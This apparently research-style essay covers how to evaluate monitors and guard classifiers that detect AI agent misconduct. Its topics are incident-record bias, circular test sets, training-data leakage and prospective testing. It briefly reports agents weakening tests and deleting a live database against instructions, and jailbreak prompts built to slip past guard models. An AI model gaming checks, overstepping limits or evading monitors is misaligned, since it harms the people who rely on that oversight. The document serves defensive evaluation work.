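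For harms that happen in private, the gap is much wider. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 there were about 4 million conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, six of which described individual cases. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and because OpenAI measured the rate of bad responses on conversations it describes as challenging. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there were about 40,000 such conversations.

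What these databases contain also depends on who finds the incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and most of those who described their methods submitted articles they happened to read. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking companies. Developers hold more detailed records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse them.

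Kumar and colleagues are explicit about what their 487 records cannot estimate: how often agents fail, how common failures are among deployed systems, which vendors' products are riskier, and how well safeguards work. The registry has no count of the agent runs in which nothing went wrong, and people seldom publish a report when a safeguard holds. (Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

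They also recorded how each event became public, which shows how much the discovery route determines what a collection contains:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

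The last two rows make up 59% of the registry but only 5 of its 184 cases of actual harm. A detector could therefore score well on the whole registry mainly by recognising the kinds of attack that security researchers tend to write up, and still be poor at catching agents that cause damage without an attacker.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could help with the disclosure filter, as it does for California's self-driving cars, but few AI systems are subject to it. Mengesha and colleagues describe the position as of May 2026:

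| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
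| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similarly small group of developers | Similar events |

At that date, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports, so evaluators outside government can't expect to build a test set from them.

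The duties also apply to one event at a time. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which tested reporting criteria on ten incidents, concludes that both the EU AI Act and SB 53 can miss harm that builds up over many small events or continues without a clear beginning. Most minor misconduct by an agent inside its developer's own systems would also fall below the thresholds.

Organizations don't always report incidents, even when they have a clear duty to. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harm events they had captured, and they reported five of those. The other ten were already in the hospitals' own systems, so the failure was entirely in disclosure.

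### When the detector helped to build the record

A record is circular if the detector under test, or an earlier version of it, found some of the recorded incidents. The detector will flag those incidents again, so they raise its score without testing it.

Suppose 100 incidents happen while a monitor is running. The monitor flags 60 of them. Staff independently notice 20, including 12 that the monitor also flagged, and the company records every incident that either of them found. Its evaluator could then choose between three test sets:

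| Incidents in the test | Number | Monitor flags | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| Everything that staff noticed | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Only what the monitor had not flagged | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The monitor's true recall is 60%, so only the second test gets it right. The evaluator should remove the 48 incidents that the monitor alone found but keep the 12 that staff also noticed. Removing everything the monitor ever flagged would leave only its misses. (It is exactly right only because staff here noticed flagged and unflagged incidents at the same rate.)

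The second test also requires that staff had a chance to notice the incidents the monitor flagged. If the monitor stops an agent before it does any damage, staff may see nothing, and their reports will mostly cover incidents the monitor missed. The evaluator can avoid this by using incidents from before the monitor went live, or from a period when it logged its flags without showing them to anyone or blocking anything.

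Incidents found by an older monitor cause a milder version of the problem. A new monitor often shares the old one's prompt or underlying model, or its developers train it on cases the old one flagged. Its score on incidents the old monitor found then largely measures how far the two agree. Those incidents are still useful for regression tests, which check whether the new monitor catches what the old one caught, but measuring true recall requires incidents found some other way.

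The people or models that confirm incidents can also make the test circular. Anthropic's widened search for break-ins, for instance, relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts. That search could have missed any kind of break-in that Claude tends to read as harmless. A Claude-based detector with the same weakness would miss those break-ins too, but its measured recall would not fall if they were never recorded.

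### Outcomes known only for the cases someone examined

A record also depends on which cases people chose to examine. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when the outcome is known only for cases that someone selected. Dunn and Beltran (2026) describe in *Beyond survivorship bias* how this affects models that predict whether a new drug will be toxic. Chemists set aside many compounds over safety concerns without testing them, so the models learn mostly from compounds that looked safe enough to pursue. A model can do well on those compounds and still be unreliable on the kinds that chemists avoided.

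Transcripts have selective labels when reviewers read only what a monitor flags. Suppose an old monitor flags 2,000 transcripts out of a million, and reviewers read those and confirm 40 incidents. The other 998,000 transcripts have no label. If the company labels them harmless, it will count any of them that a new monitor flags as false alarms, including real incidents. If it then trains a new monitor on those labels, it will teach that monitor to ignore whatever the old one missed.

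Weighting the examined cases, as in the previous section, can sometimes correct for the selection. Dunn and Beltran list three conditions for this:

- Someone measured all the factors that influenced which cases people examined.
- Among cases alike in those factors, the choice did not depend on the outcome.
- Every kind of case had some chance of selection.

Reading only flagged transcripts violates the third condition. A transcript that scored below the old monitor's threshold had no chance of being read, so its weight would be one divided by zero. Dunn and Beltran stress that no reweighting can recover outcomes nobody measured. The company has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, large enough that the estimate doesn't depend mostly on one heavily weighted incident.

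Dunn and Beltran propose an audit that follows drug candidates stage by stage and notes how many dropped out at each stage and why. A company could do the same for its transcripts, counting how many were stored, read by the monitor, flagged, reviewed by people, and added to the record. The audit should distinguish transcripts that nobody examined from those whose results exist but are inaccessible, for instance in a sealed legal file. The company can recover results from the file by asking for access, but it has to read the unexamined transcripts to learn about them.

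Such an audit shows where evidence is missing, but not what reviewers would have found there. Dunn and Beltran note that a compound chemists avoided isn't necessarily toxic, and an unread transcript is most likely harmless. The reason for each exclusion helps reviewers decide where to look first. If they skipped a batch of transcripts because they ran out of time, it probably resembles the batches they read. If they skipped all transcripts in one programming language because nobody on the team could follow them, the monitor's performance on that language is unknown.

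### Tagging incidents and reporting recall by route

The evaluator can now go through the record and tag each incident with at least three things.

The first tag records how the incident was discovered. It should allow several answers, because an incident that both staff and a monitor found independently belongs in the test, while one that only the monitor found may not. It should also allow "unknown", much as Kumar and colleagues mark facts as missing when their sources don't establish them. If nobody notes the discovery route at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* does not code the reporting channel for its 1,331 incidents, so a detector's score on that collection could not be split by route.

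Severity needs a separate tag because it doesn't determine how easy an incident is to notice. The evaluator should judge severity by the harm that occurred or could have occurred, not by how much trouble the incident caused once people knew about it.

The third tag is the date, preferably both the date the incident happened and the date someone found it. The first shows which monitor was running and so which incidents might be circular. The second can reveal bursts of attention. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports, so a cluster of reports may follow a well-known accident without any change in how often things go wrong.

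Suppose the company with the 96% score tags its 50 incidents and runs the monitor again:

| Discovery route | Incidents | Monitor flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the monitor only | 31 | 31 | 100% |
| Staff report | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Visible damage | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Random audit | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All routes | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| All routes except the earlier version | 19 | 17 | 89% |

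Without the circular incidents, recall falls from 96% to 89%, and because only 19 incidents are left, true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The monitor does worse on incidents found through routes that depend less on someone recognising misconduct, as expected if it mainly catches what people would notice anyway. The two incidents from random audits are far too few to establish this, but the company should still report them separately because they are the only ones that could enter the record without first attracting attention. Averaging them with the others would hide how the monitor did on them, which is the best reason to do more audits.

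Some records are so skewed that splitting them by route hardly helps, and a dominant source is one warning sign. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself acted. When they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. An evaluator can likewise recalculate recall without the largest source. If the score changes a lot, it reflects the kinds of incidents that source supplies as much as the monitor's ability.

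Another sign is the absence of subtle cases. The evaluator can ask someone who knows the systems well to list ways an agent could do harm without anyone noticing that day, then look for examples in the record. If there are none, either such incidents don't happen or the company can't find them, and it is usually safer to assume the second.

It is also suspicious if nobody ever found an incident by chance, for instance while debugging something unrelated or reading transcripts at random. Chance finds show that the usual routes miss some incidents. Their absence is reassuring only if people have read a lot of ordinary transcripts, so the evaluator should ask how many were read. A long gap between an incident and its discovery is similarly informative. Anthropic's fourth break-in took months to come to light, and a record in which every incident surfaced within a day or two is probably missing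 those that take longer to find.

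## Checking whether the detector has already seen the incidents

An incident found by random audit is still a poor test if information about it reached the detector beforehand. A language model trained on news stories about a coding agent deleting a company's database may flag the transcript of that deletion because it recognises the case. Its score would then be weak evidence that it can detect a similar deletion that nobody has written about.

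Leakage is harmless in a regression test, but it matters when a team presents the score as a forecast or as evidence about incidents nobody recorded. Information about the incidents can reach the detector through the model's pretraining data, fine-tuning data, later changes to prompts and thresholds, and the text of the record itself.

### Incident reports in pretraining data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes incident reports, news coverage and years of commentary, so a model tested on a past event can draw on text written after the event. Researchers who use these models for forecasting call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

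In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares soared the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A correct prediction from the original headline would therefore not have been good evidence of forecasting skill, because the model could give the right answer without the headline.

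Gao and colleagues repeated the query for many companies and dates. The model often gave a definite answer for years covered by its training data, but almost never for dates after that data ended in December 2023. Its predictions from news headlines also correlated more strongly with actual returns where its recall was stronger, so memory was affecting forecasts that were supposedly based on the headlines.

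An incident's outcome can influence what a model has learned even if the model never read the test case itself. Zhang and Stadie point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) that an outcome influences much of what people write afterwards. After a database deletion, for example, engineers may publish advice about that kind of failure without naming the company.

Even a partial hint can improve a score a lot. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the value it would have had without the leak to the truth. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original error, so the squared error falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)². With w = 0.5 it falls by 75%, and with w = 0.3 by 51%.

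A detector with a threshold can benefit in the same way. If it would score an incident at 0.4 without leakage and the threshold is 0.6, a pull of w = 0.4 raises the score to 0.64, and the detector catches an incident it would have missed. An obvious incident that would score 0.9 without leakage is caught either way. Leakage therefore inflates recall mainly through well-publicised incidents that the detector would otherwise have missed.

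Telling the model to ignore what it knows works only partly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and the rest after the latest. The models did better on the earlier questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem either. Under that instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason didn't mention later events. Yet the gap was larger for those models than for the others (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome). An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage in a monitor by reading its explanations.

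Comparing models trained with and without the later text measures look-ahead bias more directly. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this for financial forecasting. For one of its models, the later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. Most of the other models also improved, but one family did not, so the size of the bias has to be measured for each model and task.

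### Incidents in fine-tuning data

Developers often build a classifier by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on labelled examples. Test cases can get into those examples by accident. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a classifier for harmful Polish text trained on 26,248 samples, mostly from existing collections. An audit found that the training data included 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a public safety test. The team had added PL-Guard's test files as an ordinary source, so it had to stop using PL-Guard as a test. A company that keeps all its incidents in one folder can easily make the same mistake.

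In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) rescored their classifier after removing the overlapping items. Some of their results use F1, a single score calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Test | Share overlapping the training data | Effect of removing overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions) | At least 27.1% | Recall changes by less than 0.001 |
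| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |

These small changes do not show that the leakage was harmless. For S-Eval, Oblakov and colleagues removed one category of attack, on which recall was 0.996. Removing it lowers the average whether or not leakage caused that high recall. The comparison also doesn't show how well the classifier would have detected those attacks if it had never seen them. If it had caught half of them, its recall on the full test without leakage would have been about 0.76.

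The classifier missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so removing items could hardly change its recall. But the developers had used the test's source as training material, and the remaining items may resemble the ones they removed. Oblakov and colleagues say the 0.999 recall should not count as an independent estimate.

### Prompts, rules and thresholds adjusted after the incident

A team can fit a monitor to past incidents without training it. Suppose an agent weakens a test, and the team adds a line about weakened tests to the monitor's prompt. Running the new monitor on that incident mostly checks whether the added line works.

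Choosing the threshold on the test cases has a similar effect. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a detector of attacks on chatbots and tested it on 50 prompts. Its F1 was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. On 200 prompts from elsewhere, its best F1 at any threshold was 0.714, although those prompts were also of a different kind. Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

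A threshold chosen on incidents alone can be useless in practice. Górski and colleagues fitted thresholds to a test set in which 97% of the items involved crime and almost none were safe. Those thresholds flagged every safe text as crime, because the set had too few safe texts to penalise false alarms.

Teams also fit a detector to a test when they use the test results to choose which version to keep. Oblakov and colleagues used three test sets this way and reserved a fourth, on which they tested the finished classifier once. The classifier flagged 56% of the harmless chatbot replies in the reserved set, compared with 4% and 19% in two of the others. Some of that increase is probably because the reserved replies were continuations of role-play. The classifier missed 9.0% of the attacks in the reserved set, compared with 11.4% and 20.6% in the same two sets.

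A company can check this route from its own files if it keeps a dated history of every prompt, rule and threshold. Any incident the team knew about when it last changed one of these may have influenced the change. The team can still test the change on other cases of the same kind. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), for instance, describes a guardrail that its developers update after new threats and then test on examples held out from training.

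### Hindsight in the record

Even a detector that has never seen an incident can get the answer from the test input if that input is a write-up of the incident. The write-up might say that an agent deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to touch it. The original log might contain only a few database commands and, thousands of lines earlier, the instructions. A detector that flags the write-up shows only that it can recognise a description of misconduct, which is much easier than finding misconduct in a log.

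Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, measured how much the choice of record can matter. They took 5,792 repairs of one type of cockpit display and trained classifiers to identify which parts the workshop had replaced. Each repair had three written records, and the correct answers came from parts transactions. The scores below are macro-F1, F1 averaged equally over the possible answers.

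| Record | What its author knew | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's report | The symptoms | 0.33 |
| Technician's report | The diagnosis | 0.78 |
| Repair record | The repair itself | 0.91 |

Changing the model improved results by at most 0.09, far less than the 0.46 difference between results on the customer's and the technician's reports. A company that tested on technicians' reports would badly overestimate how well the classifier could sort displays on arrival, when only the customer's report exists.

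The three records also differ in author, length and purpose, and Ihshaish and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of what the author knew. Terms that named the outcome explain little, since hiding them lowered the score on the repair record by at most 0.04. Hindsight also doesn't always help much. For aviation safety reports, summaries by the analysts who also assigned the labels scored only 0.015 higher than the original accounts.

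One rule for a fair test is that the classifier may use only records that existed when the decision was due and that the live system would be allowed to read. For a monitor, this means the original log up to the moment it would have had to act. The evaluator should remove comments that investigators added and file names such as "confirmed_incident_12", and restore anything that was cut to isolate the harmful part. If the monitor can search company documents, the evaluator also has to block everything written after that moment, or the monitor may find the investigation report.

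### Why a drop on new cases may not be leakage

If a detector does much worse on new cases than on old ones, it may have already seen the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot, on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study.

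These figures are accuracy rather than recall. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were ordinary harmless chats, while the new set had only ten harmless prompts. Recall can be worked out from Young's published rates, to within a range that depends on how many of those ten each model got right:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public attacks | Recall, new attacks |
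|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but LlamaGuard caught about one attack in five in both sets, so its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the harmless chats.

Qwen3Guard's drop could still be due to the new prompts being harder to detect. Many of the public attacks ask openly for something harmful, such as a program to hijack a computer, while many of the new ones use a professional pretext, such as a supposed supplier asking how to get into a customer's database. Young, who designed the new prompts to get past the guards, acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A better test would add new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those too, contamination could hardly explain the drop.

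Neves and colleagues report that a detector called ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test. They take this as evidence of memorisation, but the difference between the two sets of prompts is a simpler explanation. The 50 prompts included attempts to override or trick a chatbot, which ProtectAI v2 is built to catch, whereas JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for harmful content. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. It would probably have failed on JailbreakBench even if it had never seen any of the 50 prompts.

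The zero also depends on the threshold. Half of the 200 prompts were harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would have given an F1 of 0.667. GuardNet's best score of 0.714 is only slightly higher.

Fomin's main experiment examines a subtler kind of leakage, in which a classifier's training data excludes the test cases but includes others from the same source. He assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

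In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator splits the data at random, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the evaluator trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one, repeating this for each dataset. Across the four models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 higher with ordinary cross-validation than with leave-one-dataset-out testing. For one model, it was 0.996 with the first method and 0.912 with the second. On a collection of attempts to extract a password, recall was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the collection and 79.4% when it had not.

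One likely reason is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and in 11 of the datasets every prompt had the same label, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. But Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed the 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, AUC changed by only 0.1 points.

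A company's test can have the same flaw if its incidents come from tidy case files and its harmless transcripts from raw logs. A classifier trained on both might learn to recognise the formatting. The evaluator should put both into the same format and, if possible, leave out all the incidents from one source or campaign at a time and retrain the classifier. Leakage through pretraining can't be removed this way, because the evaluator can't retrain the underlying language model.

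### Five checks and their limits

An incident can't have leaked into a model that was finished before the incident happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the developer's stated training cutoff, so the cutoff is not a safe boundary. The release date is safer, provided nobody has since updated the model or its instructions. For a company's own detector, the relevant date is that of the last change to its model, prompt or threshold.

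Testing only on incidents that happened after a model's release leaves few to use. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) examined a test of whether AI agents can find security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. About 36 of the test's 40 code repositories were older than the models. The replacement test contained 22 incidents, all of which happened after every tested model's release. Even a detector that caught all 22 could have a true recall as low as 87% on incidents of that kind. A late date also doesn't make an incident a fair test if it belongs to a campaign whose earlier cases were in the training data.

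The evaluator searches the training files, the examples in the prompt and the rules for near-duplicates of each test incident. Oblakov and colleagues did this by looking for shared sequences of words. They tested the search by adding copies of test items to the training data and confirming that it found them.

Setting the similarity threshold for removing training examples is difficult. An early rule based on four-character sequences would have removed 92–96% of candidate training examples. The rules that replaced it left 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 prompts overlapping, even though Aegis-2.0 was one of the sets they were meant to protect. Word searches also miss translations. The English version of the Russian injection test showed an overlap of only 0.07%, although it contains the same items. Companies that build on another developer's model usually can't search its pretraining data.

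**Recall before and after the cutoff.** Leakage should make recall higher on incidents from before the model's training cutoff, but a drop after the cutoff doesn't prove leakage. Zhang and Stadie ruled out leakage by testing five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cutoff, and four still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. A model's knowledge gradually goes out of date after its cutoff. A detector's recall may fall for the same reason, because jailbreaks and agents' tools change.

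The check can also miss real leakage, since newer incidents may happen to be easier. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from these other effects, however many cases there are. One of the comparisons by Li and colleagues has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered late 2024, had a Brier score of 0.136 on questions from that period. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, had 0.204 (lower is better). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage, but DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge may also have contributed.

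One of Zhang and Stadie's two solutions is to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, because background knowledge should go stale gradually. This needs many incidents close to the cutoff, but a company with 50 incidents in two years would have only about four within a month of it.

The other is to use a second model whose training data ended before all the incidents. Suppose the monitor's cutoff falls between 2025 and 2026, and the company has 20 incidents from each year:

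| | 2025 incidents caught | 2026 incidents caught | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 points |
| Second model | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5 points |

The second model's drop can't be due to leakage, so we can use it as an estimate of how much harder the 2026 incidents are. Subtracting it from the first model's drop leaves 10 points for leakage. This assumes that the passage of time would affect both models' performance equally without leakage, and the estimate here depends on just two incidents.

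**An evaluator can reword the incidents and change the names**, dates and file paths, then check whether the monitor still flags the transcripts. A drop in recall suggests that the monitor was relying on those details, but the rewording may also have made the incidents harder to detect. Oblakov and colleagues' classifier caught 99.9% of the Russian injections and 88% of the English translations. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model of the same size, had an even larger gap, at 89% and 73%, so the classifier's drop is not clear evidence of memorisation. An evaluator should therefore always run a second detector on both versions.

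A detector whose score doesn't drop when the incident descriptions are changed may still have seen the incidents. Gao and colleagues note that hiding names removes some of the cues that trigger recall but leaves subtler ones. Rewording the descriptions but keeping the names is an even weaker test, because a model that has fully memorised an outcome can give the right answer however the question is phrased.

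An evaluator can check whether the detector has already seen an incident by giving its underlying model the opening of a published incident report and asking for the rest. If the model supplies details it couldn't have guessed, such as the number of records lost, it has almost certainly seen an account of the incident.

Gao and colleagues' query is easier to score because the model has to give the outcome rather than the wording. For incidents, the evaluator could name a company and a date, ask whether an AI agent caused damage there that day, and allow "unknown". The questions should include companies and dates with no known incident, since a model that also answers "yes" to those isn't recalling incidents.

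Even if the model can't complete the report, it may have learned something useful from text about the incident. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes another way to look for such knowledge, which is to split a model's explanation into separate claims and check whether each relies on information from after the relevant date. But Li and colleagues found that leaked knowledge can improve an answer without appearing in the explanation.

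### Reporting recall by exposure

The evaluator can add the results of these checks to each incident's tags. The company with the 96% score had 19 incidents that did not come only from an earlier version of its monitor. Suppose it sorts those 19 by exposure before running the monitor:

| Exposure | Incidents | Monitor flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened after the last change to the monitor | 8 | 6 | 75% |
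| Known to the team when it last changed the monitor | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Exposure unclear | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Both misses are among the eight incidents that the monitor can't have seen. That would happen by chance about one time in six, so it is only weak evidence that leakage raised the score on the others. But only those eight can be used to forecast recall on new incidents of this kind, and with so few, that recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

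## Running the test: frozen detector, original inputs, ordinary traffic

Eight incidents are too few for a useful forecast, so the company needs more cases that can't have influenced its monitor. The most reliable way to get them is to stop changing the monitor on a stated date and collect the incidents that become known afterwards. The evaluator then has to reconstruct the inputs the monitor would have received at the time, decide what counts as a catch, and run the monitor at the same threshold on ordinary traffic. A careless choice at any of these steps can change the result by tens of percentage points.

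### Freezing the detector

Seismologists have detailed rules for this kind of test, because their field has a long history of disputed predictions. Since 2007, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has tested forecasting models from many research groups on earthquakes that happened after the groups submitted them. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, distinguish three kinds of test, each of which has a counterpart for monitors:

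| Test | Earthquake forecast | Company's monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Compare the model with past earthquakes | Run today's monitor on old incidents | The team may have built the monitor around those incidents |
| Pseudo-prospective | Fit the model to earlier earthquakes and test it on later ones, all in the past | Build a monitor from 2025 material and run it on 2026 incidents | The team already knows what happened in 2026 |
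| Prospective | Fix the forecast and wait for earthquakes | Freeze the monitor and wait for incidents | It takes time, and few incidents may happen |

In a pseudo-prospective test, knowledge of the later cases can unintentionally influence the design. An engineer who remembers a leaked password from 2026 may well think to add a rule about passwords to the "2025" monitor. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) therefore treats such tests as preparation for prospective ones or a complement to them.

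There is also a shortcut, which *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls delayed prospective testing. Researchers run the test later but isolate the model from anything that happened after the forecast date. A company that archived its monitor a year ago can run that version on every incident that has surfaced since. The score will describe the archived version, which may be worse than the current one, but the company gets it in a day instead of a year.

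A model can look like an improvement on the data used to fit it but not on later data. In 2014, David Rhoades and colleagues combined the most informative earthquake model for California with other models, and fitted the combinations to earthquakes from 2006 to 2010. On those earthquakes, five combinations did significantly better than the original model, even after a statistical penalty for their extra parameters. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 16 combinations on the 40 earthquakes of the next ten years, and none was significantly better than the original. Forty earthquakes can't rule out a small improvement, especially as seven of them came from one sequence near Ridgecrest in July 2019. Still, a company relying only on the 2014 results would have switched models for a benefit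 that the later data did not confirm.

CSEP requires researchers to specify their forecasts "with zero degrees of freedom", meaning that nothing is left to decide later. For a monitor, that means fixing the model version, prompt, threshold, any documents it can search, and how the software splits long transcripts. If the monitor runs on another company's model, that company may update the model without notice. The evaluator can check for this by regularly rescoring a few saved transcripts to see whether the scores change.

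A test plan written in advance can easily leave something out. In August 2026, a developer of monitors for AI agents publicly registered a detector, its threshold, a scoring rule and four predictions before the transcript for the test was available. The developer also published a hash of the detector, a fingerprint that would reveal any later change. A day later, the developer had to add a rule for dividing transcripts into steps, because the number of steps was the denominator in one of the predictions.

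A company can run the frozen monitor silently alongside its current one, storing every score but blocking nothing. The current monitor keeps working as usual, so the test doesn't leave the company unprotected. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* describes a similar test, in which CSEP ran 27 models automatically from 2007 to 2018. The models produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, which researchers later compared with 597 earthquakes.

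The main drawback of a prospective test is how long it takes. The company confirmed 50 incidents in two years, so it would need more than two further years to collect 59, the number a monitor must catch without a miss to show 95% recall. By then, the agents and the monitor will both have changed. Schorlemmer and colleagues face the same problem with earthquake forecasts that cover 50 years. They note that one earthquake can refute a model that had ruled it out, but a model technically can't pass until the whole period is over. A company can publish a pseudo-prospective score now, label it as such, and add the prospective results as they come in.

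### A drug-safety test built on dates

Drug safety offers the most detailed example of how to build a dated test. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Algorithms search these reports for drugs and medical events that appear together more often than expected. In the past, the two largest sets of test cases for these algorithms consisted of side effects that were already well known.

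Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, argued that known side effects are a poor test of whether an algorithm can find new ones. One reason is that once a side effect is public, doctors may report it more often or prescribe the drug differently, so the reports given to the algorithm differ from those made before anyone had recognised the problem. The same probably happens with AI incidents: after a well-publicised database deletion, engineers are more likely to report similar cases and to restrict what agents can delete.

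Norén, Caster and colleagues (2014), in *Zoo or Savannah?*, also argued for testing on emerging side effects instead of established ones. The title compares established side effects to zebras in a zoo, which are easier to spot than zebras in long grass. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, found that only a minority of the available test sets included emerging side effects with dates.

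To build such a set, Harpaz and colleagues started from the safety changes that the FDA approved to drug labels in 2013. They extracted 975 candidates, each consisting of a drug, an event, a date and the section of the label that changed. Ten rules reduced these to 91. Seven of the rules remove side effects that probably weren't new in 2013, and three remove events that would be hard to test for. Most have a natural counterpart for AI incidents:

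| Reason for exclusion | Example from 2013 | Counterpart in an incident record |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier label already listed it | Muscle pain with Arimidex, on the label since 2009 | A "new" incident that engineers had discussed in an old ticket |
| It is a form of a known effect | A type of fast heartbeat with Agrylin, whose label already listed fast heartbeat | A known jailbreak with a few words changed |
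| Another version of the drug was already linked to it | Hallucinations with slow-release clonidine | A failure already seen in the agent's previous version |
| Trials before approval had found it | Retinal damage with Potiga | A failure that testers found before launch |
| The event is too general | "Hypersensitivity" with Aromasin | "Unsafe behaviour" |
| The harm depends on another condition | Liver damage from valproate in patients with certain genetic disorders | Damage that depends on permissions the log doesn't show |

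Harpaz and colleagues then merged synonyms and replaced brand names with active ingredients, which left 62 pairs of a drug and a side effect. At the same rate of exclusion, a company with 50 incidents would keep about five. That is discouraging, but most of the excluded cases would have tested whether the detector recognises problems its developers already knew about, and they can still go into a regression suite.

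The set also needs negative controls, which are cases the detector should not flag. Harpaz and colleagues made 75 of them by randomly pairing drugs and events from the positive cases, then checking that the drug's label did not list the event. The number of times each drug or event appeared in the positive and negative sets differed by at most one. Without this balance, an algorithm could do well by giving high scores to drugs that tend to have many side effects. A company can do something similar by matching each incident with harmless sessions that involved the same team, tools and type of task.

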